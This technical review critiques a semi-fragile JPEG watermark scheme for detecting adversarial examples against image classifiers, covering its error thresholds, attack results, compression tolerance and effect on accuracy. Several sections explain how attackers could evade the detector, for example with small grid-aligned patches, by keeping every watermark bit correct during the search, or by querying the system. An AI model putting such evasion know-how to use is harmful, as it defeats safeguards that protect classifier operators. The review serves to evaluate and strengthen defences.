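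The bits read from a photograph aren't independent either. In a plain mid-grey picture, every DCT coefficient is zero, so Sun and Yang's detector reads every watermark bit as 0. If the secret watermark bits were all zeros, the detector would accept this picture with no bit errors.

Choosing the secret bits at random solves this problem. About half of them will be 1, so the grey picture will fail. For any picture made without knowledge of the secret, each bit read back has an independent one-in-two chance of matching, however regular the picture is, so the bound holds exactly. The detector must also check for those particular bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested detectors for TrustMark, a trained watermark, that look for any valid message. These detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures, so the researchers recommend checking for the expected message.

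An attacked picture is different, because it starts with the right bits and the attack changes only some of them. If an attack flips each bit independently with the same probability, a 224 by 224 picture passes this often:

| Chance that a bit flips | Expected errors | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 31 | 52% |
| 1.5% | 47 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 63 | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 1,568 | below $10^{-867}$ |

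The chance that the detector accepts an image therefore falls from near certainty to almost zero between 0.5% and 2%. More bits would make the drop even sharper.

Treating bit errors as independent is an idealization, because the four bits in a block share a reference. A disturbance that changes eight references and nothing else causes 32 errors, and the detector rejects the picture. If harmless processing changes the reference in 0.5% of blocks and leaves the carriers alone, the expected BER is 0.5%, as in the first row of the table. But the errors come in groups of four, so the detector would reject about 4.6% of pictures instead of 0.02%. Errors can also cluster on a larger scale, because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar content and an attack may concentrate on one object.

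### What one average hides

Clustering can also help an attacker, because the BER doesn't depend on where the errors are. Suppose an attacker completely scrambles 15 blocks of a 224 by 224 picture and leaves the other 769 unchanged. The 15 blocks hold 60 watermark bits, and about 30 of them will be wrong, which is within the limit of 31. The picture therefore passes about 65% of the time. With 12 scrambled blocks it passes more than 98% of the time, and with 7 it always passes, since they hold only 28 bits.

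Fifteen blocks, for example a rectangle of 24 by 40 pixels, make up 1.9% of the picture. A scrambled area produces errors in half of its bits, so an error threshold of 1% allows damage to about 2% of the picture, whatever its size.

An area of this size can be enough to mislead a classifier. *LaVAN* (2018) confined visible adversarial noise to a small patch covering up to 2% of the picture, away from the main object. With full access to the network, the attacker made it give wrong answers with very high confidence. In a 224 by 224 picture, a square patch covering 2% is about 32 pixels wide. If the attacker lines it up with the block grid, it covers 16 blocks and passes about 45% of the time. A badly placed patch touches 25 blocks and would probably cause too many errors to pass.

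Sun and Yang tested FGSM, PGD and CW, which can change pixels anywhere in the image, but they did not test patch attacks. The final rounding is unlikely to help against them, since a patch can change pixel values by much more than a quantization step.

### Checking block by block

To detect local tampering, the verifier can count wrong bits within small regions as well as across the whole image. A single block is too small a region, because all four of its bits will be correct by chance in 1 out of 16 scrambled blocks. A three-by-three group of blocks has 36 bits, and about 18 of them will be wrong if an attacker has scrambled all nine blocks.

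The detector could slide such a window across the picture and reject the picture if any window has more than 12 errors. A fully scrambled window would go undetected 3.3% of the time. If harmless processing changed 1% of the references and nothing else, four of the nine references in a window would have to change to cause a false alarm. A 224 by 224 picture has 676 window positions, and the chance of a false alarm in at least one of them is less than 1 in 1,000. This calculation again assumes that blocks fail independently, so a real system would need to use recompressed photographs to set the error limit. It would also have to keep the overall BER check, because damage spread thinly over the picture may not push any window over the limit.

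*Semi-Fragile Image Watermarking Using Quantization-Based DCT for Tamper Localization* (Amrullah and Ernawan, 2026) describes a way to find the edited parts of an image by checking each 8 by 8 block. The embedder adjusts two low-frequency coefficients in each block so that they satisfy one of three relations, such as being equal. A formula with secret starting values determines the relation for each block. The detector flags every block where the relation no longer holds. It then corrects these flags by flagging any unflagged block with at least three flagged neighbours and unflagging any flagged block with four or fewer.

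The tests used ten standard photographs, with edits such as deleting an object or copying one part of the picture over another. The map was 97.58% accurate on average. When the edits were combined with processing such as JPEG compression, noise or blur, average accuracy was 96.44%, though it was 88.25% for one difficult combination. The method tolerated JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 90.

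Amrullah and Ernawan also report a true positive rate of 96.03%, but it isn't obvious what they count as a positive. Their compression tests give a rate of 100% for unedited pictures, which makes sense only if a positive is an untouched block. On that reading, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of the untouched blocks in edited pictures. These false flags matter little to someone looking at a map of the edits. But a 512 by 512 picture has 4,096 blocks, so a gate for a classifier couldn't reject a picture just because a few blocks were flagged.

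The neighbour rule removes stray flags, but it can also remove correct ones. If an attacker changes an isolated square of two by two blocks, each block has only three flagged neighbours, so all four lose their flags and an area of 16 by 16 pixels can disappear from the map. This is a reasonable compromise for finding deleted objects, which are usually larger, but an attacker who knows the rule could try to use a patch small enough to go unflagged.

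*Dual-Guard* (2026), which marks pictures made by diffusion models, uses its map to decide whether a picture has been altered. Intact blocks match nearly all of their expected bits, and altered ones match about half. By default, the detector raises an alarm if more than 1.17% of the area looks altered (Sun and Yang's threshold allows 2%) and an overall consistency score has also dropped. The second condition reintroduces an average over the whole picture, which could hide a small patch, so the detector skips this condition for large regions that clearly don't match.

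Local checks are also sensitive to ordinary processing. *VeriOrigin* (2026) evaluates its maps with the F1 score, which combines the share of the flagged area that was altered with the share of the altered area that the detector flagged. The score was 0.986 on clean images and 0.959 under the strongest noise tested, but it fell to 0.421 under strong blur.

Si and Lyu (2025), in *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points*, locate changes without a watermark. They save a picture repeatedly with the same JPEG table until it stops changing, which they prove always happens. If someone later edits the picture, saving it once more changes the edited blocks and so reveals where they are. However, the method uses no secret, so an attacker can re-save the altered picture the same way until it is stable again. Sun and Yang's watermark bits don't have this weakness. Their detector already reads the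 bits block by block, so adding a local check would not require changing the marked pictures.

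## How the scheme performed against attacks

In 2021, Sun and Yang tested the system on 1,000 photographs chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set. They attacked ResNet50V2, a convolutional network from 2016, and used only photographs that it classified correctly both before and after watermarking. The detector's threshold was 0.01. They used three attacks that were standard at the time (FGSM, PGD and CW), all dating from 2017 or earlier.

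### The attacks and the two measures

Every attack was targeted, meaning the attacker tried to make the network give one particular wrong answer, which Sun and Yang picked at random for each picture. They ran FGSM with $\epsilon$ set to 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and PGD with $\epsilon = 8$. For CW they set $\kappa = 0$, the hardest case for a detector.

These attacks normally start from a picture already decoded and resized for the network. Resizing would have destroyed the watermark before the attack began, so Sun and Yang adapted the attacks in the attacker's favour. They decoded the JPEG file without rounding the pixel values and treated the resizing as the network's first layer, which let the attacker compute changes to the full-size picture. They then saved the result with the picture's own quantization table.

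The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector rejects. Sun and Yang's text mistakenly defines it as the share that the detector accepts. Their tables use the usual definition, since they list a detection rate of 0% for an attacker designed to get past the detector every time.

The effective false negative rate (EFNR) is the share of attacked images that the detector accepts and that change the classifier's output to a wrong label. Any wrong label counts, even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted, so in this respect the measure is strict on the defence.

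### Three attackers

Besides the static attacker, who doesn't know about the watermark, Sun and Yang built two adaptive attackers who do. The type 1 attacker uses a technique by Richard Shin and Dawn Song to find changes that still fool the network after the image is converted back to JPEG. The type 2 attacker runs an ordinary attack, then adjusts the result so that every watermark bit reads back correctly.

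Each cell gives the detection rate, then the EFNR:

| Attack | Static | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 2$ | 99.7%, 0.2% | 99.8%, 0.1% | 0%, 0.1% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 4$ | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.0% | 0%, 0.0% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 8$ | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.0% | 0%, 0.4% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 8$ | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 0.0% | 0%, 1.5% |
| CW, $\kappa = 0$ | 34.1%, 4.7% | 38.4%, 25.3% | 0%, 0.0% |

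Sun and Yang's abstract accurately reports a "near zero" EFNR for FGSM and PGD but doesn't mention CW, the most successful attack. Using CW, the type 1 attacker got harmful versions of about 253 of the 1,000 pictures past the detector.

The static results deserve the least weight. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since resisting one is the bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner included one in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even then, and according to the guide they regret not making this explicit. Nine of the 15 results in the table come from FGSM. According to the guide, its inventors proposed it to demonstrate that networks behave linearly and never intended it as a strong test.

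### Why passing the detector did so little harm

The type 2 attacker's correction restores the last three binary digits at all 16 possible positions in each block. This keeps every watermark bit correct, but it also cancels any change smaller than about four steps at those positions.

The smallest step among the 16 coefficient positions is 10, so a change to a coefficient has to reach about 40 to survive. With $\epsilon = 8$, an attack can change each of a block's 64 brightness values by at most 8, which limits the total squared change to $64 \cdot 8^2 = 4096$. The DCT preserves this total, and changing one coefficient by 40 accounts for 1,600 of it, or 39%. An attack can therefore change at most two of these 16 coefficients in a block by that much, and usually it won't change any by that much.

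The attacker's changes to the other 48 brightness coefficients and to the colour channels survive the correction. Sun and Yang attribute the low EFNR to the correction together with the detector's rounding to quality-50 steps, which they say "essentially undoes" the attack. This explanation works best if the detector rounds the whole picture. If it rounded only the five secret coefficients in each block, it would be surprising that 985 of the 1,000 PGD pictures still got the right label.

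The 0.0% for CW is weaker evidence than it looks. With $\kappa = 0$, the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one, so almost any later adjustment to the picture will restore the right class. PGD keeps altering the picture up to its allowed limit, and some of its effect can survive a correction. PGD was also the most successful type 2 attack, with 15 harmful pictures.

### Why CW's small changes escape

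The smallest change that fools the network, which is what CW looks for, is often too small to disturb the watermark.

The normal model for bit flips gives a rough idea of how small an attack's change must be. A carrier with a step of 11 flips about 1% of the time if the change has a standard deviation of 2.1, and 14 of the other 15 positions have larger steps and tolerate more. An attack can therefore typically move these coefficients by about 2 and stay near the threshold. If it changes only the 16 low-frequency positions, the root-mean-square brightness change is about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM with $\epsilon = 2$ can move the same coefficients by up to about 4, which flips a carrier with a step of 11 about 17% of the time.

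The chance of acceptance drops so sharply that the threshold works almost like a limit on the size of the change. On this reading, the 38.4% detection rate is roughly the share of pictures for which the type 1 CW attack needed a change above that limit.

The detector accepted most of the static attacker's CW pictures, about 659, but only 47 of these (7%) changed the network's output. Sun and Yang attribute this to JPEG conversion, whose rounding easily disrupts such finely tuned changes. The type 1 attacker accounts for that rounding during the search, and 253 of its 616 accepted pictures (41%) changed the output. Its more robust changes were slightly larger, which raised the detection rate by about four percentage points, but the number of accepted pictures that changed the output rose more than fivefold. A stricter threshold catches more of these pictures but makes the detector less tolerant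 of recompression.

It isn't clear how much of the protection comes from the watermark, because Sun and Yang don't report how the network would have performed if the detector had accepted every picture. For the type 1 CW attack, the EFNR without the check must lie between 25.3%, if none of the 384 rejected pictures would have fooled the network, and 63.7%, if all of them would have. The watermark may therefore have stopped anywhere from none of the harmful pictures to more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend settling this kind of question by removing parts of a defence and repeating the attacks.

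### Whether the adaptive attackers were strong enough

A defence can look strong because its testers used a weak attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and bypassed every one, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

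The type 1 attacker uses Shin and Song's 2017 technique, which accounts for JPEG compression but ignores the watermark. The attacker's CW pictures passed the detector because the changes made to them happened to be small. The search did not favour pictures that would pass.

Sun and Yang designed the type 2 attacker for their own defence, but that attacker considers the watermark only after the search has ended. The search may mostly produce low-frequency changes, which the correction then removes. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks succeeded because they took the detector into account during the search, and Tramèr and colleagues likewise advise attacking the whole defence at once where possible, including any processing of the picture before it reaches the classifier. The type 2 results therefore show how often an ordinary attack survives a severe correction. An attacker who respected the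 same restriction throughout the search could do considerably better, but nobody has measured how much.

Such an attacker would have many unrestricted coefficients to change. In a colour picture stored at full resolution, each area of 8 by 8 pixels has 192 coefficients, 64 for brightness and 128 for colour, and the type 2 restriction applies to only 16 of them. Those 16 matter a great deal to ImageNet classifiers, and the detector's rounding makes the others harder to exploit because their quality-50 steps are mostly large. But the type 1 CW attack shows that changes can survive the rounding, and the type 2 attack shows that an attacker can keep every bit correct. Sun and Yang didn't test an attacker who tried to do both, which is the most serious gap in the evaluation.

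The type 2 attacker also keeps all the bits correct, which is more cautious than necessary because the detector would allow 1% of them to be wrong.

Rounding can make a defence look stronger than it is. It hides the effect of tiny changes, so an attacker cannot use gradients to find which ones would help. Standard attacks may then fail even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues list quantization among the steps that can cause this, and recommend that testers replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the attack. Type 1 uses a similar approximation for the JPEG encoding, but not for the detector. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018 relied on hiding gradients in this way, and adaptive attacks defeated all seven.

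Sun and Yang's watermark won't necessarily fail just because many other defences have. It has a secret key, while the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied kept nothing secret from the attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept such a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The key and bits are easy to replace because they are random numbers, but that doesn't settle whether repeated queries would reveal them.

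However, the type 2 attacker passes every time without knowing the key. The defence then depends on how much harm the attacker can do with the changes that remain after rounding, and other defences that relied on this kind of protection have a poor record.

### Mismatches between the attacks and the system

For each picture, Sun and Yang's attacks tried to produce one wrong label chosen at random from the 999 available, whereas EFNR counts any wrong label. An attacker who accepted any wrong label might have had more success. Tramèr and colleagues note that papers proposing defences normally use such untargeted attacks, because a network that resists them also resists targeted ones, while resisting targeted attacks doesn't guarantee resisting untargeted ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both, since in practice a search for one particular class sometimes works better than an untargeted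 search.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in tests of defences that add extra "dummy" classes to a network to catch adversarial examples. Ordinary attacks count a move from the right class to a dummy class as a success, although the defender can recognise the dummy class and avoid harm. The tests therefore overrate the defence. With the watermark, FGSM and PGD alter images to fool the network without accounting for the watermark bits, so many of the images that fool the network are still rejected.

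Another problem is that Sun and Yang tested PGD only at $\epsilon = 8$, the easiest setting for the detector. Because $\epsilon$ is an upper limit, an attacker who may change pixel values by 8 can also change them by less. A properly adapted attack should therefore never do worse when the limit rises, and Carlini and colleagues treat any such drop as a sign that the attack is flawed. In the static FGSM tests, the EFNR fell from 0.2% at $\epsilon = 2$ to zero at 4 and 8. This is a difference of only two pictures, but it's also what one would expect from an attack that always uses its full allowance and so sets off the detector. The perfect scores against PGD show that the detector catches large changes, but not that it would catch every attack limited to changes of 8.

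Sun and Yang also report each attack separately, but a real attacker can choose among them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. Sun and Yang don't give this combined rate, but their table implies that it is between 25.3% and 32.3% for these attacks alone. The lower figure assumes that the type 1 CW attack succeeded on every image that another attack succeeded on, and the higher one, which is the sum of all the EFNRs, assumes that no two attacks succeeded on the same image.

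### How far 1,000 pictures go

Several entries in the table are zero, but the true rates could be higher. If a true rate were 0.3%, a test of 1,000 pictures would still find no harmful ones about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper limit is 0.3%. The corresponding 95% ranges are about 0.8% to 2.5% for the type 2 PGD test, which had 15 harmful pictures, and about 23% to 28% for CW, which had 25.3%.

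These limits account only for chance in the selection of photographs. They don't allow for a better attack, another network or an attacker who selects the pictures. Selection by the attacker matters particularly for type 2, because that attacker knows the detector will accept the picture and can check its effect on a copy of the network before sending it. An average success rate of 1.5% could be enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong answer and has many pictures to choose from.

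The choice of photographs may also have helped the defence a little. ResNet50V2 mislabels about a third of the validation set, and Sun and Yang left those pictures out. This is common practice, since an attacker gains little by causing an error that the network would have made anyway. But they also left out pictures that the network labelled correctly until they were marked, and these may have been among the easiest to attack.

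All the attacks were against ResNet50V2. Sun and Yang used two other networks, MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3, to measure how marking affects accuracy, but reported no attacks on them. The watermark works the same way with any network, but the EFNR depends on how the network responds to the changes that remain after rounding.

### Attacks outside the test

Sun and Yang say their methods don't depend on how one measures the size of an adversarial change, so local patches, which they didn't try, are a fair test.

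Other patch defences have had mixed results against adaptive attackers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 comparison of defences for systems that locate objects in a picture, found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained robust. Defences did relatively well if they used complex or random models, or relied on properties that all patches share. None of them used a secret watermark, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a block-by-block check of the bits would do.

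Sun and Yang also left out attackers who have no copy of the network. They mention that such an attacker could build the adversarial example on a different network and hope that it transfers, or send many pictures to the real system and learn from its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the second approach into attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores and attacks that need only its final label. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing these weaker attackers even though an attacker with a full copy of the network should in principle do at least as well. If a weaker attacker does better, that is a strong sign that the stronger attack is flawed. This check would have been useful here because the detector's rounding may interfere with attacks that follow gradients. The system's accept or reject decisions also give a querying attacker information about the secret.

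Sun and Yang also omit some details needed to repeat the experiment. They name the software package that supplied the attacks and give the values of $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$, but not the number of steps that PGD and CW took. Stopping an attack too early makes any defence look better. Carlini and colleagues consider the number of steps especially important to report, and suggest doubling it to see whether the attack improves.

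### No later test of the scheme

No replication of the experiment, attack on the scheme by other researchers or direct successor to it appears to have been published from 2022 to 2026. Sun's master's thesis (September 2021) reported the same headline results but adds no independent evidence. Despite its title, *Can Image Watermarking Efficiently Protect Deep-Learning-Based Image Classifiers?* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a method for protecting intellectual property, not this scheme. Researchers have continued to work on semi-fragile watermarks for other purposes, such as deepfake detection (*DeepForgeSeal*, 2025).

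The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that the scheme is secure. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one set out to retest existing ones, so most defences never face an independent attacker. Those that do have often failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and calls for testing against strong adaptive attackers.

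Retesting is becoming easier because AI agents can now do some of the work. In the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 37% of defences taken from real research code and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching. Those agents used models available in 2025, so current agents could probably break more.

Such a test needs a working copy of the defence, which is often hard to get. The benchmark's makers found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Sun and Yang's paper doesn't link to any code. The embedding and reading rules are simple enough to program from the description, but anyone retesting the scheme would have to decide how much of the picture the detector rounds, and the EFNR could depend heavily on that choice.

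## Tolerance of compression, image quality and missed attacks

Most of the CW pictures got past the detector because it tolerates errors in up to 1% of the watermark bits. It needs some tolerance because resaving a legitimate picture as a JPEG can also flip bits. A lower threshold catches more attacks but rejects more legitimate pictures. Larger quantization steps would protect the bits from recompression, but they would also make the watermark more visible and let larger attacks go undetected.

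Sun and Yang measured how many bits recompression flips, how much the watermark changes a picture and how it affects classification. They didn't report how many legitimate pictures the detector rejects after recompression, which an operator would most want to know when choosing a threshold.

### Errors after repeated recompression

Sun and Yang saved marked pictures again up to five times and then read the bits. For each save, they picked a quality factor at random from 50 to just under 100. Errors accumulate because every save rounds the coefficients again:

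| Recompressions | Average BER | Average wrong bits in a 224 by 224 picture | Highest possible share of pictures above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00067 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.0082 | 26 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.021 | 66 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 119 | 100% |

The last column follows from the averages by Markov's inequality. If more than 82% of the pictures had a BER above 0.01 after two recompressions, the average would be above 0.0082 even if the rest had no bit errors.

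Sun and Yang conclude that the watermark is "very robust" to one or two recompressions, and that the average BERs support a threshold of 0.01. For one recompression this is reasonable, because the detector can have rejected at most 6.7% of the pictures. For two, the average of 0.0082 is compatible with almost any rejection rate. If every picture had a BER of 0.0082, the detector would accept them all. If 60 out of 100 pictures had a BER of 0.002 and the other 40 had 0.0175, the average would be the same, but the detector would reject 40. Sun and Yang define a rejection rate that would show how many pictures the detector rejected, but they don't report it.

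Judging from JPEG's arithmetic, the errors were probably distributed unevenly across the pictures. In a file of quality 96, which is typical of ImageNet, the carriers are certain to survive two more saves if the two quality factors add up to more than about 154. Roughly 40% of random pairs meet this condition. If the references have the same protection, those pictures have no errors, and the remaining 60% must average about 0.014 for the overall average to be 0.0082. That is above the threshold, so the detector probably rejected a sizeable share of the pictures after two recompressions.

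By the same arithmetic, an operator who controls the quality settings can do much better than these averages. Two saves at quality 85 add up to 170, so every carrier in a quality-96 file should survive both, apart from small errors in converting to pixels and back. Two saves at qualities 60 and 70 have no such guarantee. Operators therefore need to know which programs will save the pictures, and at what quality, before relying on a rule such as "two recompressions are safe".

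### What a stricter threshold catches

Sun and Yang repeated the type 1 CW test, in which the attacker's changes are designed to survive JPEG conversion, with three lower thresholds. The last column of this table follows from the two before it:

| Threshold | Wrong bits allowed in a 224 by 224 picture | Detection rate | EFNR | Share of accepted pictures that fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
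| 0.01 | 31 | 38.4% | 25.3% | 41% |
| 0.0075 | 23 | 54.6% | 16.7% | 37% |
| 0.005 | 15 | 67.5% | 12.3% | 38% |
| 0.0025 | 7 | 85.1% | 5.8% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0025 stopped 195 of the 253 harmful pictures that had got through, but Sun and Yang say the watermark then tolerates only one recompression. Even one may be a problem, because an average BER of 0.00067 is consistent with up to 27% of pictures exceeding the stricter threshold. In a 224 by 224 picture, two blocks with a changed reference bit produce eight errors if their carriers are intact, which is enough to cause a rejection.

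The two intermediate thresholds are less useful than they look, because the average BER after two recompressions is 0.0082, which is above 0.0075. An operator who can do without the second recompression might as well consider 0.0025, which catches far more attacks. If the pictures are never recompressed, the threshold could be zero, because an unchanged marked file always reads back perfectly, though Sun and Yang didn't test any threshold below 0.0025.

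Stricter thresholds removed harmful and harmless pictures in about the same proportion, so the share of accepted pictures that fooled the network hardly changed. Among these attacked pictures, a low BER therefore does not indicate that a picture is harmless.

If 40% of the 384 pictures rejected at the 0.01 threshold would also have fooled the network, then without the check the attack would have succeeded on about 41% of all the pictures. On that estimate, the check stopped nearly four in ten harmful pictures at a threshold of 0.01 and about six in seven at 0.0025. These estimates may be too low, because the rejected pictures had more wrong bits, and the larger changes behind those errors may also have fooled the network more often.

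All of this applies to an attacker who ignores the watermark bits. A lower threshold does not stop the type 2 attacker, who keeps every bit correct.

### How much the watermark changes a picture

The usual measure of how close a marked picture is to the original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the two pictures, so a higher PSNR means a closer match. Sun and Yang measured a PSNR of 39.34 ± 1.13 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of about 7.6, or a typical pixel value change of 2.75 on the 0 to 255 scale.

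It is possible to estimate this figure from the embedding rule. The embedder first rounds a carrier to the nearest multiple of its quantization step $q$. If the original values are spread evenly between multiples, the rounding error lies anywhere between $-q/2$ and $q/2$, and its mean square is $q^2/12$. The embedder then sets the last binary digit. Half the time the digit is already right, and otherwise the coefficient moves by a whole step, which adds $q^2/2$ on average. The total per carrier is

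$$\frac{q^2}{12} + \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{7q^2}{12}$$

In the standard quality-50 table, $q^2$ averages 324 over the 16 possible positions, so each carrier contributes a squared error of about 189. Only four of a block's 64 coefficients are carriers, and the DCT preserves the total squared change, so the MSE is $189 \cdot 4/64 = 11.8$ and the PSNR is 37.4 dB.

This estimate assumes that all 16 positions are equally likely to hold a carrier. If the reference is always the lowest of the five chosen frequencies, the carriers tend to have larger steps, and the estimate falls to 37.0 dB. The estimate also assumes that coefficient values are evenly spread, but many coefficients in real photographs are close to zero. Rounding barely changes those, so if all the carriers were close to zero, only the $q^2/2$ term would remain and the estimate would rise to 38.1 dB.

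The measured PSNR is still one to two decibels higher than these estimates. Clipping at pure black and pure white reduces some changes, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap in most photographs. Sun and Yang's program may instead follow Lin's gentler rule rather than the formula in their paper. The mean squared error per carrier would then be $q^2/3$ and the PSNR about 39.8 dB, much closer to the measurement.

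Sun and Yang call the watermark imperceptible and illustrate this with one photograph, alongside a version attacked by FGSM with $\epsilon = 8$. The attack clearly changes the photograph more than the watermark does. An attack that moves every pixel value by 8 has a PSNR of about 30 dB. But with $\epsilon = 2$ the PSNR is about 42 dB, so the watermark changes a picture more than the weakest FGSM attack they tested. The watermark does less harm than that attack because its changes are unrelated to the classifier.

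They don't report a test with human viewers. PSNR averages error over the whole picture, so it can't rule out visible traces in a clear sky or a blank wall, where Lin found such changes could show.

### Changing the step size or the number of bits

Doubling all the steps would quadruple the squared error, which would lower the measured PSNR by about 6 dB, to about 33 dB. The bits would then survive a single save at a quality as low as about 25 and have more margin for repeated saves at higher qualities. But an attack would have to move a carrier twice as far to flip its bit, so the detector would miss more of the small changes that CW makes.

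Halving the steps would raise the PSNR to about 45 dB and make the bits react to changes half as large, but the bits would be certain to survive a single save only at a quality of about 75 or higher. For the check, small steps are therefore better in every respect except tolerance of compression.

Smaller steps could weaken the rest of the defence, however. If the detector also used them to round accepted pictures, more of an attack would reach the classifier. The type 2 attacker would also have more freedom, because that attacker's correction cancels changes below about four steps, so smaller changes would survive. Sun and Yang tested only one set of steps, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

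Another option is to write fewer bits. Using two carriers per block instead of four would halve the squared error and raise PSNR by 3 dB. A 224 by 224 picture would still hold 1,568 bits, easily enough to recognise the watermark, but the detector would monitor fewer coefficients, so its BER would be a noisier measure of damage.

Sun and Yang's picture quality compares well with that of some newer systems, in which neural networks learn to write and read the bits. *FractalForensics* (2025) tested two semi-fragile watermarks of this kind, FaceSigns and SepMark, on pictures of faces and found a PSNR below 35 dB for both. SepMark also carries only 128 bits, while Sun and Yang's method would write 4,096 into a 256-by-256-pixel picture. But SepMark has to survive blurring, resizing and noise as well as JPEG compression, so we would expect it to change the picture more. According to *Deep Learning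 for Image Watermarking*, a 2026 review, no single network design yet combines robustness, invisibility, capacity and low computing requirements.

### What marking does to classification

Sun and Yang ran three networks on the whole ImageNet validation set before and after marking it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five:

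| Network | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Loss (points) | Top-5 before | Top-5 after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 67.00% | 66.51% | 0.49 | 87.81% | 87.43% | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.85% | 69.63% | 1.22 | 89.80% | 89.01% | 0.79 |
| InceptionV3 | 76.85% | 76.66% | 0.19 | 93.30% | 93.00% | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.63 | | | 0.49 |

These losses are small, and Sun and Yang describe them as insignificant, but MobileNetV2 lost more than six times as much top-1 accuracy as InceptionV3. MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones and other small devices, so it is a likely choice for processing pictures near the camera that took them.

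The table compares accuracy before and after watermarking, but apparently without the detector's rounding. If that rounding covers the whole picture, it could easily reduce accuracy more than the watermark does. Sun and Yang don't give a separate figure for the rounding's effect.

Later studies of other watermarks suggest that the effect depends heavily on what the model is trained to detect. In *Nested Attention Network for Robust Medical Image Segmentation Under Digital Watermarking*, Zedan, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) trained models on unmarked scans to outline brain tumours and lung nodules, then tested them on unmarked scans and on copies with three different watermarks. The watermarks lowered the score for overlap between the model's outline and the correct one by 0.15% to 0.44% on the brain scans and by 0.19% to 0.29% on the lung scans. In the group's earlier work on classifying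 medical images, accuracy fell by at most 0.15%.

Zedan and colleagues report that the losses on the brain scans were not statistically significant, but their test may have been too weak to detect a real loss. They trained each model five times, and if the test compared those five runs, the result could not have been significant at the usual 5% level even if the marked scans had scored lower every time. Their watermarks were also much fainter than Sun and Yang's, with a PSNR of 47 to 62 dB. At 47 dB, the squared error is about a sixth of what it is at 39.34 dB.

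Deepfake detectors, which look for the faint traces that image generators leave, are much more sensitive. In *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on real and fake faces. On average, the detectors recognised 43.07% of the unmarked fakes, compared with 37.97% of fakes marked with MBRS, a trained watermark, and 37.54% of those marked with SepMark. Watermarking slightly raised accuracy on real faces. Wu and colleagues think the watermarks overlap with the traces the detectors need.

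In that study, MBRS had a PSNR of 44.31 dB and SepMark had a PSNR of 38.52 dB. SepMark's squared error was therefore almost four times as large, but the average loss was nearly the same for both. A high PSNR doesn't guarantee that a watermark is harmless to a model.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, found larger losses. On the Celeb-DF-v1 dataset, the SRM detector was right 93% of the time on unmarked pictures, 79% when all the pictures carried MBRS and 39% when they all carried FaceSigns. Two other detectors, CORE and MINet, also scored above 90% without a watermark. With MBRS, CORE fell to 59% while MINet stayed at 91%, so the harm from the same watermark can vary greatly between detectors.

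These results don't carry over directly to Sun and Yang's watermark, because it uses low frequencies, while trained watermarks, according to Yu and colleagues, typically add patterns at high ones. Still, a factory classifier that looks for hairline cracks may depend on faint details as much as a deepfake detector does. Its operator would need to measure the loss in performance on that classifier, since the ImageNet results are a poor guide to it.

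An operator could try to recover the lost accuracy by retraining the classifier on marked pictures, but this can backfire if some classes carry the watermark more often than others. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) showed this with detectors of synthetic speech. Müller and Debus measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often. A detector trained on unmarked recordings had an equal error rate between 10.7% and 16.4%, regardless of which test recordings carried a watermark.

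They then trained a second detector with the watermark on all the fake recordings and none of the real ones. Its error rate was 0.7% when the test recordings followed the same pattern, but 31.2% when none carried the watermark and 74.6% when only the real ones did. It had learned to recognise the watermark instead of the fakes. Training on marked and unmarked copies of every recording reduced the error rate on unmarked recordings to 14.4%.

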